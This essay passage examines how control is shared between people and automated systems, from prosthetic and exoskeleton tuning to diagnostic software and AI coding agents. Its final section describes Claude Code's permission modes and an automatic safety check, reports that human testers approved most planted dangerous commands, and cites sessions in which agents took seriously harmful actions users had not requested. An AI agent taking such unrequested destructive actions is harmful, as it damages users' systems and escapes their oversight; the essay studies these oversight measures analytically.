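To bring a cup up, sideways and towards her face, she has to switch joystick modes partway through. If the software treats this as a demonstration, it may infer that she likes the cup to move in a series of straight lines. She might prefer a smooth diagonal, which the joystick doesn't let her demonstrate.

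In *Learning to walk with an adaptive gain proportional myoelectric controller*, Koller, Jacobs and colleagues (2015) used muscle activity to control how much an ankle exoskeleton helped its wearer. The device determined how hard to push by multiplying the strength of the wearer's muscle signal by a number called the gain, which the software adjusted at every stride according to the same signal. The researchers tested it on eight healthy people and described it as a way for users to choose the gain they preferred. But the muscle signal could also change because the wearer is tired or has nearly lost their balance, and neither is a choice about how much help to have.

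People also change how they move in response to the device. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which runners wore a spring between their legs. The spring made each leg easier to swing, and the runners began taking shorter, more frequent steps because this saved them still more energy. Software tracking their steps might have inferred that they preferred short ones, even though they had taken longer ones without the spring.

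Several prosthetists who worked with Shepherd and Rouse noticed that some patients hid changes in ankle stiffness by using their knee differently. An observer could have seen almost no change in the patient's walk and missed that the patient disliked the new setting.

### Wearer, clinician or optimiser

The wearer, a clinician or an optimiser can choose the settings of an artificial foot or an exoskeleton. An optimiser is software that tries different settings and measures the results, often to find the setting that minimises the wearer's energy use. Researchers estimate energy use from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the wearer's breath. The two proposals from the first section imply different choosers, at least if task performance is measured by energy use.

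#### Amputees and prosthetists

Shepherd and Rouse asked seven amputees and seven prosthetists to judge the stiffness of the same prosthetic ankles. Each amputee walked up and down a ten-metre path 39 times, three times at each of 13 stiffness levels in random order, while two to four prosthetists watched from the side. After each walk, the amputee and the prosthetists indicated whether they would make the ankle stiffer or softer, without seeing each other's answers. The researchers defined a person's preference as the level at which they were equally likely to give either answer.

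On average, the prosthetists preferred an ankle 26% stiffer than the amputees did. They disagreed with two of the amputees by 40% to 50%, but largely agreed with two others. For comparison, adjacent stiffness categories of one common commercial prosthetic foot differ by about 11%.

The amputees were also much more consistent than the prosthetists. When an ankle was 5.6% stiffer than they liked, a typical amputee asked for a softer one 84% of the time. For prosthetists to be that consistent, the ankle had to be 23% too stiff. This makes sense, since the amputees could feel the ankle and the prosthetists had to judge by eye. The amputees also had more practice with the device before the test.

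The amputees' consistency doesn't show that they were right. A foot of the wrong stiffness can contribute to an uneven walk and eventually to back pain, which nobody can feel during a 15-second trial. The prosthetists may have had good reasons to prefer a stiffer foot. Shepherd and Rouse say they had no independent measure of the best stiffness and warn against reading too much into the disagreement.

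Consistent choices also don't show that the amputees cared very much. Shepherd and Rouse point out that people may have a precise preference and still be quite satisfied with something else. This is a problem for the choice model, in which consistent answers imply that one option scores far higher than the other. Ruth might always pick one cup movement because it is slightly smoother, but not mind getting the other.

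The researchers then let each amputee and one prosthetist talk and agree on a stiffness. The agreed stiffness usually fell between their separate preferences, but was not consistently closer to either. One amputee, who had chosen very consistently alone, moved a long way towards the prosthetist's choice because they trusted the prosthetist to know what was best in the long term. In another pair, the prosthetist mostly deferred to the patient because the changes were too small to see.

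That amputee had preferences about both the ankle's stiffness and who should decide it. A dial would have recorded only how the ankle felt, while the conversation also revealed the wish to follow expert advice. But a patient may choose differently with an expert in the room, so it helps to ask the patient alone first.

#### Energy and what wearers can feel

An optimiser needs a measure that changes with the setting. When Clites and colleagues varied the stiffness of an artificial ankle by up to 30% either side of each amputee's preference, the amputees' energy use didn't change measurably. Minimising energy would therefore have given an optimiser almost no basis for choosing a stiffness, although the amputees preferred a particular one. Of the 25 measures of movement that the researchers analysed, only the match between the artificial ankle's movement and the other ankle's was at its best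 near the preferred setting.

Preferred stiffness also had no clear relationship with body weight, which manufacturers use to recommend a prosthetic foot. Seven people are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result suggests that a weight chart is a poor substitute for asking users which stiffness they prefer.

Exoskeletons affect how much energy their wearers use, but wearers may not notice. In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022), ten able-bodied people walked on a treadmill in powered ankle exoskeletons that changed their help every two minutes. After each change, participants gave a thumbs up or down to say whether they were now working harder. Most gave about 100 answers over three or four days, and the researchers compared these with measurements of their breath.

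Energy use had to change by 22.7% on average before people could judge the direction of the change correctly 75% of the time. The best exoskeletons save about 14% compared with walking without one. On the researchers' fitted curve, a wearer with average sensitivity would judge a 14% change correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing. Sensitivity varied widely, so some people could probably feel the saving while others could barely tell. The participants were also comparing different kinds of help, and might have found it easier to compare help with no help.

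People can benefit from using less energy without noticing the difference. Medrano and colleagues describe experiments in which people adjusted their step width, or their way of walking in an exoskeleton, to use less energy. Their bodies seem to respond to energy use, or to something closely related, without them being able to report it.

The popcorn makers who preferred the joystick had experienced how long it took, but an exoskeleton wearer who chooses a setting that uses 10% more energy may not know that it does. T(α*) − T(α_u) still measures the performance lost, but it doesn't show that the wearer thought the loss was worthwhile. A designer could find out whether they do by displaying how much energy each setting uses and letting them choose again.

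Wearers also notice things that an energy measurement leaves out. *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* (2017) compared two ways of controlling a powered hip exoskeleton. People didn't necessarily prefer the controller with which they used less energy. Some liked the steadier one because every step felt nearly the same.

#### Newer exoskeleton results

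In 2022, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse let people tune an ankle exoskeleton by touching a blank grid on a tablet. One direction on the grid changed how hard the device pushed, and the other changed when it pushed. Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022) explains that the researchers rearranged the grid between trials so that participants couldn't find their setting by touching the same spot again. All 24 still returned to a preferred setting by feel. Newman (2022), in *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, reports that first-time users took an average of one minute and 45 seconds to find their preferred setting.

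How hard the exoskeleton pushes is closer to a control preference than ankle stiffness is, because it affects how much of the work the wearer does. None of the 24 people chose the strongest push. They may have wanted to do more of the walking themselves, but a hard push at the ankle can also be uncomfortable or make someone feel unstable.

Participants in the 2026 study by Schäfer and colleagues could change only the timing of the hip exoskeleton's push, not its strength. With their chosen timings, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton switched off. After allowing for the device's weight, the researchers estimate that participants used 13.1% less energy than they would have walking without it. Other hip exoskeletons, including some tuned by optimisers, have achieved a similar reduction.

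The wearers' preferred timings differed widely, by up to 22.5% of a stride. The researchers then moved each timing by up to 8% of a stride either way and found no significant effect on energy use. Within that range, at least, following the wearer's preference seems to have used little or no extra energy. The researchers changed only one timing at a time and didn't run an optimiser on the same people, so some participants might have saved more energy with a very different combination of timings.

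Choosing the timing didn't make people feel fully in control. On a scale from 0 to 1, their sense of agency averaged 0.80 without help from the motors and 0.49 with the help they had tuned. Perhaps they needed more practice with the device. They may also have wanted a gentler push, which the study couldn't detect.

Wearers can usually choose faster than an optimiser can. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, people aged 65 and over did four hours of training and optimisation while software changed four settings every two minutes to look for a combination that would make them walk faster and use less energy. This process would exhaust many of the people who need help with walking. Researchers must also decide how to weigh speed against energy use, so the choice still depends on human judgement.

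Pairwise comparison offers a compromise. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) describes tuning four settings using the wearer's preferences. As ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* explains, the software picks two options based on earlier answers, the wearer chooses one, and the software offers another to compare with it. The wearer doesn't have to understand or search through the settings, but can only choose from what the software offers.

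### When preferences change

A preference can be very repeatable under one set of conditions and still change with the task. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, when the artificial ankle was 1.5° off their preferred angle, seven amputees asked for a change in the right direction 84% of the time. But on a 10° ramp, they wanted the toes 7.8° higher on the way up and 5.3° lower on the way down. Six of the seven people tested by Clites and colleagues preferred a softer ankle at their usual walking speed than when walking faster or slower.

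Practice also changes what people want. Newman reports that first-time users in the study by Ingraham and colleagues chose more help as they gained experience. People already familiar with exoskeletons chose much more help than the beginners did. Exoskeleton Report suggests that learning about the technology may directly change how people use it, but people who had taken an interest in exoskeletons may have been bolder to begin with. The change among the beginners is better evidence that practice has an effect, because it occurred in the same people over time.

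Many trials end before users have got used to the device. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy use kept falling with practice for about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days. Their own participants made their choices within about 15 minutes of starting to tune, after a short introduction to the device. Amputees can take several weeks to adapt to a new foot. A designer who measures someone's preference on the first day should therefore expect to measure it again.

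Novelty can push a first choice in either direction. The popcorn makers may have liked the joystick partly because it was new. A beginner nervous about a powerful exoskeleton may set its help low at first, then want more after a week without a fall. Both would accept more help over time, but for different reasons. A beginner who starts by relying on automatic help could instead come to want less.

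### Checking whether the answer is right

As with the dial on the robotic arm, people who leave a setting alone may not have bothered to change it. Schäfer and colleagues started everyone with the same four timings and argue that this had little effect, because the final choices varied so much. But the choices could vary widely and still all be closer to the starting point than they would otherwise have been. The researchers recommend random starting points for future studies in which users search without guidance.

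Frequent changes are ambiguous too. One participant in that study tried 111 settings, while nobody else tried more than 36. This participant spent less time on each setting, so they took about as long overall as the others. Software that counted adjustments as complaints would have rated this participant as much harder to please than the others.

People's satisfaction sometimes reveals little about what they want because they have had too little choice. Prosthetists in Shepherd and Rouse's study said they tried only one prosthetic foot 84% of the time when a patient was due a new one. Patients who say they are happy with that foot may never have tried a better one. They may also have lowered their expectations to match what was available, which raises an ethical question as well as a measurement problem.

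A designer could check Ruth's setting by asking her to choose it again from a random starting point, several times in one day and then on other days. If her answers vary as much within an hour as they do between weeks, she is probably unsure or can't feel the difference, and the arm can use the average. If they agree within each session but change between lunch and evening, averaging would give her a setting she never chose, so the arm should store two settings or ask her which one she wants.

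## Decision support and the wish to decide

Ruth can feel whether her arm works the way she likes, but people often can't tell whether they have made a good decision. Somebody else may also be the one who suffers from a bad decision.

Suppose Ruth has a cough and a fever, and her doctor, Amir, has to decide whether she has pneumonia. He has software that suggests a diagnosis based on her X-ray and test results. The decision is his, but Ruth will stay ill if he gets it wrong.

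### Four ways to share a decision

Two possible diagnoses, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, can't be averaged the way a robot can blend two commands into one movement. Designers therefore divide a decision between the user and the software by choosing when the software shows its recommendation and who makes the final choice.

| Form | What the software does | What it leaves to Amir |
|---|---|---|
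| Advice on request | Gives an opinion if he asks | Whether to ask, and the diagnosis |
| Advice by default | Shows an opinion on every case | The diagnosis, which he makes with the software's answer in front of him |
| Decision with a veto | Orders treatment unless he cancels it | The chance to stop a mistake he notices |
| Automatic decision | Orders treatment | Nothing in this case, though he may have chosen to use the software |

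The arbitration weight α is a poor measure of control here. It is 0 with either kind of advice, because Amir makes every decision that takes effect, but a doctor who always copies the software's answer has only nominal control.

### Adjusting an algorithm

Forecasts are an exception, because a person can adjust the machine's number up or down. Researchers can therefore measure how much control people need before they will use the machine at all.

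Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person would. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, recall their earlier finding that most people would rely on an algorithm until they saw it err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people can prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and cite everyday use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. The two findings are compatible if people are willing to use an algorithm at first and become less willing when it fails.

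Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and earned more for smaller errors. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and varied what participants who chose the model could do with its forecasts.

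| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (laboratory)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 points | 76% |
| **Experiment 2 (online)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 points | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 points | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 points | 68% |

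If the model predicts the 60th percentile, someone with a two-point allowance can choose anything from 58 to 62. That can't correct much when the typical error is 17.5 points, yet nearly as many people chose to use the model with this allowance as with one five times larger. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily more. They didn't test an allowance of one point or 20, so the effect may have limits. Participants also used only about half or two-thirds of their allowance.

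A small allowance also limits how much users' adjustments can increase error. Moving every forecast two points the wrong way would raise the model's average error from 17.5 to 19.5 at most. A designer can therefore calculate the largest possible increase in error before giving users this kind of control.

In both experiments, the groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, because more of their members used the model. A third experiment suggests that the adjustments themselves didn't help. In its first round, when the researchers assigned each person a method, people who had to accept the model's forecasts did significantly better than people who could change them freely, and about as well as people who could change them by up to ten points.

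Participants then saw their results and chose a method for a second round. These were the average errors:

| Method chosen | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model, moved by up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, changed freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so some of the differences between these groups may reflect who chose each one. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered the limited option did better overall.

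These figures help explain how control can improve results by increasing use of the model, even if users never improve a forecast. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by an average of 24.5 points and the model's by 18.2. If 47% of people use the model, the average error is 21.5. If 68% use it, the average error falls to 20.2.

If users can refuse to use a system, a designer who cares only about task performance still has a reason to give them some control, because α* does no good if nobody accepts it. That reason disappears when an employer can make people use the system.

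Distrust of machines may not explain why people want this control. In another experiment, the forecasts came from either an algorithm or another person. The option to adjust them raised acceptance from 46% to 69% for the algorithm and from 21% to 41% for the person.

None of these participants were professional forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may do harm when the user has important information that the algorithm lacks. Amir may have such information, because he can hear Ruth breathing.

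### Making people think before they see advice

Amir can also give up control without meaning to, by accepting whatever the software suggests. When people follow wrong advice, researchers call it over-reliance. One remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing the moment of decision so that people have to think. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared five ways of presenting AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three forcing designs made participants ask for the advice, answer once before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

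| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When wrong AI advice appeared immediately, participants answered correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Participants were free to reject every suggestion, but that freedom gave them little protection against the AI's mistakes.

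The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not improve accuracy overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that accuracy on the questions it got right was about 67% with forcing, compared with 72% when the advice appeared immediately. People who became better at rejecting bad advice seem to have rejected some good advice too.

Buçinca and colleagues write in their summary that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The ratings only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from each other in ratings or performance. The arrangement participants liked least was having no AI.

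The claim rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse. This could be because forcing people to think annoys them, or because people who like an AI are more inclined to believe it, whatever the design.

People with a high "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying mental effort, showed a clearer dislike of the forcing designs. They rated them 3.44 for willingness to use, compared with 3.75 for immediate advice (p = 0.03), although they gained the most from them. People low in this trait showed no such preference. Perhaps those who enjoy thinking were already doing it and resented the delay. A design that makes Amir wait for advice gives him more of the decision to make but less say over how he makes it, so he could want to decide for himself and still dislike it.

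### Accuracy now or skill later

A designer can also vary the help from one question to the next. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained software to choose among four kinds of help: none, an explanation without an answer, an answer with an explanation, or advice on request. The task was to pick the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person.

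The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. Theirs was "offline", meaning that it learned from the records of 142 earlier participants and didn't experiment on new ones. The reward was:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the user correctly answers a later question on the same topic without help. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much learning counts relative to accuracy now.

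Suppose, using invented numbers, that showing the answer gives a user an 80% chance of being right now and a 50% chance later, while an explanation alone gives 65% both times. When λ is 0, showing the answer scores 0.80 and the explanation 0.65, so the software shows the answer. When λ is 1, showing the answer scores 0.50 and the explanation still scores 0.65, so the software gives the explanation. The two options score the same when λ is 0.5.

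In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants whose AI assistance was optimised for accuracy made more correct decisions than those who always received an answer and an explanation. Some groups also outperformed the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition scored 75% with the optimised assistance, compared with 71.4% for the AI.

But the researchers had labelled the AI's wrong suggestions for the software, and it learned to withhold help on many of those questions. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Software that could detect its own wrong diagnoses could change them, so these results are a generous estimate of what Amir could expect.

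Optimising for learning was less successful. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more if their software optimised for learning rather than accuracy, but not significantly more than if it always gave them the answer and an explanation. In the second experiment, the objective made no significant difference to learning. People who learned more did not enjoy the task less in either experiment, which is some evidence that users don't always dislike what makes them think.

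The records also showed that people low in need for cognition opened advice on request 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those high in need for cognition. For the first group, advice on request was often the same as no advice.

Better explanations may help people learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested software that predicts what the user is likely to choose and explains why its own suggestion differs. Compared with ordinary explanations, these improved users' own skills without reducing their accuracy, though users still relied too much on the AI.

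The researchers chose λ in the reinforcement learning experiments and did not ask participants whether they would rather be right or learn. Amir might want a high λ early in his career. Ruth has no reason to want one at her appointment, although patients he sees in ten years might benefit from what he learned to her detriment.

### When a person improves on the AI

The accuracy case for giving Amir the final say depends on whether he and the software together do better than the software alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

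People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses were mostly in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as in many diagnoses. Tasks such as writing or making images showed an average gain, but it was not statistically significant.

The result depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one study, including two with opposite results. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%.

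In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. If so, granting a user's wish to decide harms performance more when the user is less skilled and needs more help.

The participants may have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies and finds that most did not encourage this learning through measures such as telling people whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI achieved alone when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The reanalysis compares different studies, so other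 differences between them could explain the pattern. But Amir may also lack this feedback, because he may never find out whether a patient he sent home got better.

Research on newer AI shows the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task.

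AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures could be wrong. The general pattern is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, mostly manual analysis.

### Doctors with and without AI

Recent clinical trials mostly test large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI assessed the case separately and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

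| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 85% (AI's opinion first) or 82% (doctor's opinion first) | 90% |

In the 2024 trial, giving doctors a language model made no significant difference, even though the model alone did much better. In the later trial, clinicians whose workflow made them compare their reasoning with the AI's did clearly better than those using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored highest, but the difference from the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. Whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first also made no significant difference. If that result holds up, Amir could reach his own diagnosis before seeing the software's without making his patients worse off.

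Other trials confirm that AI can help doctors, but the design matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI help and 75% with it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice had a large effect on accuracy in radiology. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy significantly.

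In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 specialists judged 504 videos of growths found during colonoscopies, and they did better with an AI's help than either they or the AI did alone. Correct advice influenced them more than incorrect advice, which suggests that they could often tell the two apart. This fits the pattern that people add most when they know when to trust the AI.

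*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues that researchers should compare AI alone, humans alone, and humans with AI, though many don't compare all three. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared usual care with care assisted by a language model, using the records of 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle. A hospital can use such a comparison to decide whether to give its cardiologists the software, but not to establish whether the cardiologists improve on what the software would have done alone.

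Even a three-way comparison may overstate the AI's ability if it uses written cases, because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down. Amir has to do this himself, and a system that diagnoses from his notes depends on how well he does it. So a high score for AI alone supports letting it interpret the findings, but not necessarily letting it run the whole appointment.

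### When the patient bears the harm

Suppose the software alone would correctly diagnose 90 in every 100 of Amir's patients, while Amir using the software would correctly diagnose 85. If he insists on the final say, five more patients in every 100 get the wrong diagnosis. These figures are invented, and nobody has established such a gap in real appointments.

Ruth bears the consequences of her own spills, and the people who gave up winnings to keep a decision mostly lost their own money. But Amir would be reducing his patients' chance of a correct diagnosis. His enjoyment of making decisions, however sincere, can't justify that.

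He might offer a better reason, that he notices things the software doesn't, such as how frightened Ruth looks. This is a claim about accuracy, and the hospital can test it by checking how often he is right when he overrules the software. If he usually is, both proposals favour letting him do so. But he may remember his successes better than his mistakes. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* points out that if people could predict when the algorithm was wrong, they could use that knowledge to improve it. The article also argues that failing to use better decision tools in hospitals already does harm.

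Amir might argue instead that doctors who never make a diagnosis will forget how, and that patients will need them when the software fails. Here he is appealing to the interests of future patients, which deserve weight. But he could keep his skills without having the final say over Ruth's treatment, by recording his own diagnosis before he sees the software's or by practising on old cases.

His own interests count too. Buçinca and colleagues cite decades of research linking competence and autonomy at work with motivation and well-being. If two arrangements are equally good for patients, the hospital should let him have the one he prefers. It might also accept a few extra minutes per appointment to keep him in a job he finds worthwhile, as long as other patients don't suffer from the delay. A wheelchair user who takes ten extra minutes to make popcorn doesn't have to meet these conditions,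 because she is using her own time.

The experiments on adjustable forecasts suggest another reason to give Amir some control. If he can choose whether to use the software, requiring him to accept all its answers may lead him to stop using it. Moving a forecast by two points has no obvious medical equivalent, but a hospital could let doctors overrule the software if a colleague agrees. The justification would be that patients get better care when doctors use the software, so it would no longer hold if doctors used the software just as much without the power to overrule it.

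The patient may also have a view about who should decide, like the amputee in Shepherd and Rouse's study who chose to follow the prosthetist's advice. That was one person in a study without AI, so we can't infer from it what most patients want.

Ruth may want a human doctor even if she knows the software is more accurate, perhaps so that she can question the person responsible. Her wish then deserves a kind of respect that Amir's doesn't, because she is accepting the risk for herself. To make that choice, she would need to know how large the risk is.

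Ruth has a stronger claim to decide on her treatment than on her diagnosis, because the choice of treatment depends partly on whether she would rather recover at home or in hospital, while her wishes have no bearing on whether she has pneumonia. A system could predict the outcome of each option better than Amir and still not know which one she would choose, which Amir wouldn't know either without asking her.

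## Delegating work to AI assistants and agents

Ruth is planning a weekend away. If she asks a chatbot which hotels have step-free showers, it gives her advice, much as Amir's diagnostic software does for him. She could also have it draft a message to one of the hotels, which she can change before anybody else sees it. If she lets it book the room, the software acts, and she may only find out afterwards what it did.

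Software that acts this way is called an AI agent, and is usually a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser. It can carry out dozens of steps from one instruction. Ruth probably doesn't want to approve every click, but she may want to approve the payment.

### When the agent has to ask

Designers divide control between the user and the agent mainly by deciding when the agent must stop for permission. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer programs, has settings that cover most of the possibilities. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how people use them.

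| Setting | What the agent does | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Asks before every action | A yes or no each time |
| Approval by category | Takes the kinds of action the user has allowed in advance and asks about the rest | Writing the rules, or clicking "don't ask again" |
| Automatic with a safety check | Takes any action that a second program judges safe | Interrupting, and answering when the check blocks something |
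| Automatic with no check | Takes every action | Interrupting, or inspecting the result |

The third setting, "auto mode", runs a safety check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval.

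A user can also approve a plan before the agent starts, or set limits such as a budget. Limits suit Ruth's trip because she can say that the room must cost under $200 without foreseeing each step.

As with Amir's software, α is a poor measure of the user's control. It would be 1 in every row of the table, because the agent carries out all the actions.

### Experienced users hand over more

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code users, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. The share was above 40% for people who had used it at least 750 times, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

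The same summary gives an interruption rate of 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users hand over more yet interrupt more often, possibly because they supervise the agent as it works instead of checking each action beforehand. A user who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it, whereas one who approves each step can say no.

The rise does not necessarily mean that people want less control once they trust the agent. Claude Code required approval of every action by default when Anthropic collected these figures, and the company acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit preferences they already had. For those users, α_u did not change.

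People who leave also affect the figures. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run, and the other 80 always approve each step. If all of the first group stay but only 30 of the second do, the share who let it run rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. Experienced users may also give the agent different work, or use a better version of it.

Some people hand over control because they are tired of being asked for permission. Anthropic reports that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission requests and were moving towards bypassing the checks altogether. An engineer who turns off 200 prompts might have preferred to keep five useful ones, but the settings didn't offer that option.

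Claude Code users are also an unusual group. They spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. Ruth books a trip twice a year, so she may never build up that much experience.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans, except for people who had set a different default. Many people will keep the default, as with the dial that started at 0.5, so recorded delegation will rise after that date even if nobody's preferences have changed. Assigning defaults at random would reveal more about what people want.

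### Approving without looking

Approving every step may give users less control than it seems to. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though this doesn't prove that they have stopped reading them, because most requests are for routine commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

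Adding the human to the automatic check would have made little difference. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

This is the best available evidence that handing over control can be rational. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would do $10,000 of damage. If a user catches an extra 6 in every 1,053 dangerous commands, checking each request prevents about six cents of damage on average. If each check takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs about 17 cents and isn't worth making. The damage, time and wage are invented, and the result depends on them. If the damage were $100,000, each check would prevent about 57 cents of damage and be worth the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

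A user who wants to avoid disasters should therefore usually welcome auto mode, because the approvals she gives up gave her very little control.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have read less closely than an engineer would at work. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when people let it run for longer. Its article reports how many dangerous commands auto mode stopped in the experiment, but not how many harmless ones. The missing figure matters because a check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones and still be useless.

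In Anthropic's data from real work, among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs.

Users examine plans far more closely. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Similarly, the owners of robotic arms were happy to let the arm do repetitive jobs as long as they set those jobs up. Users may reject a plan only because the agent misunderstood what they wanted, in which case they are expressing a preference about the result. Either way, the user knows something that the agent doesn't, so under both proposals from the first section, the agent should ask about the plan.

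### What developers want their models to do

Settings determine when an agent checks with the user, but the model also needs a policy for instructions that are vague, unwise or contradictory. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its policy in a document called the Model Spec. In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) wanted its models to follow instructions except for specific categories of harmful requests, and to give users the information they needed to make their own decisions.

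OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec says a model shouldn't aim for the user's immediate approval. It also shouldn't privately decide what the user "really" wants, which OpenAI warns could be paternalistic. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it mustn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

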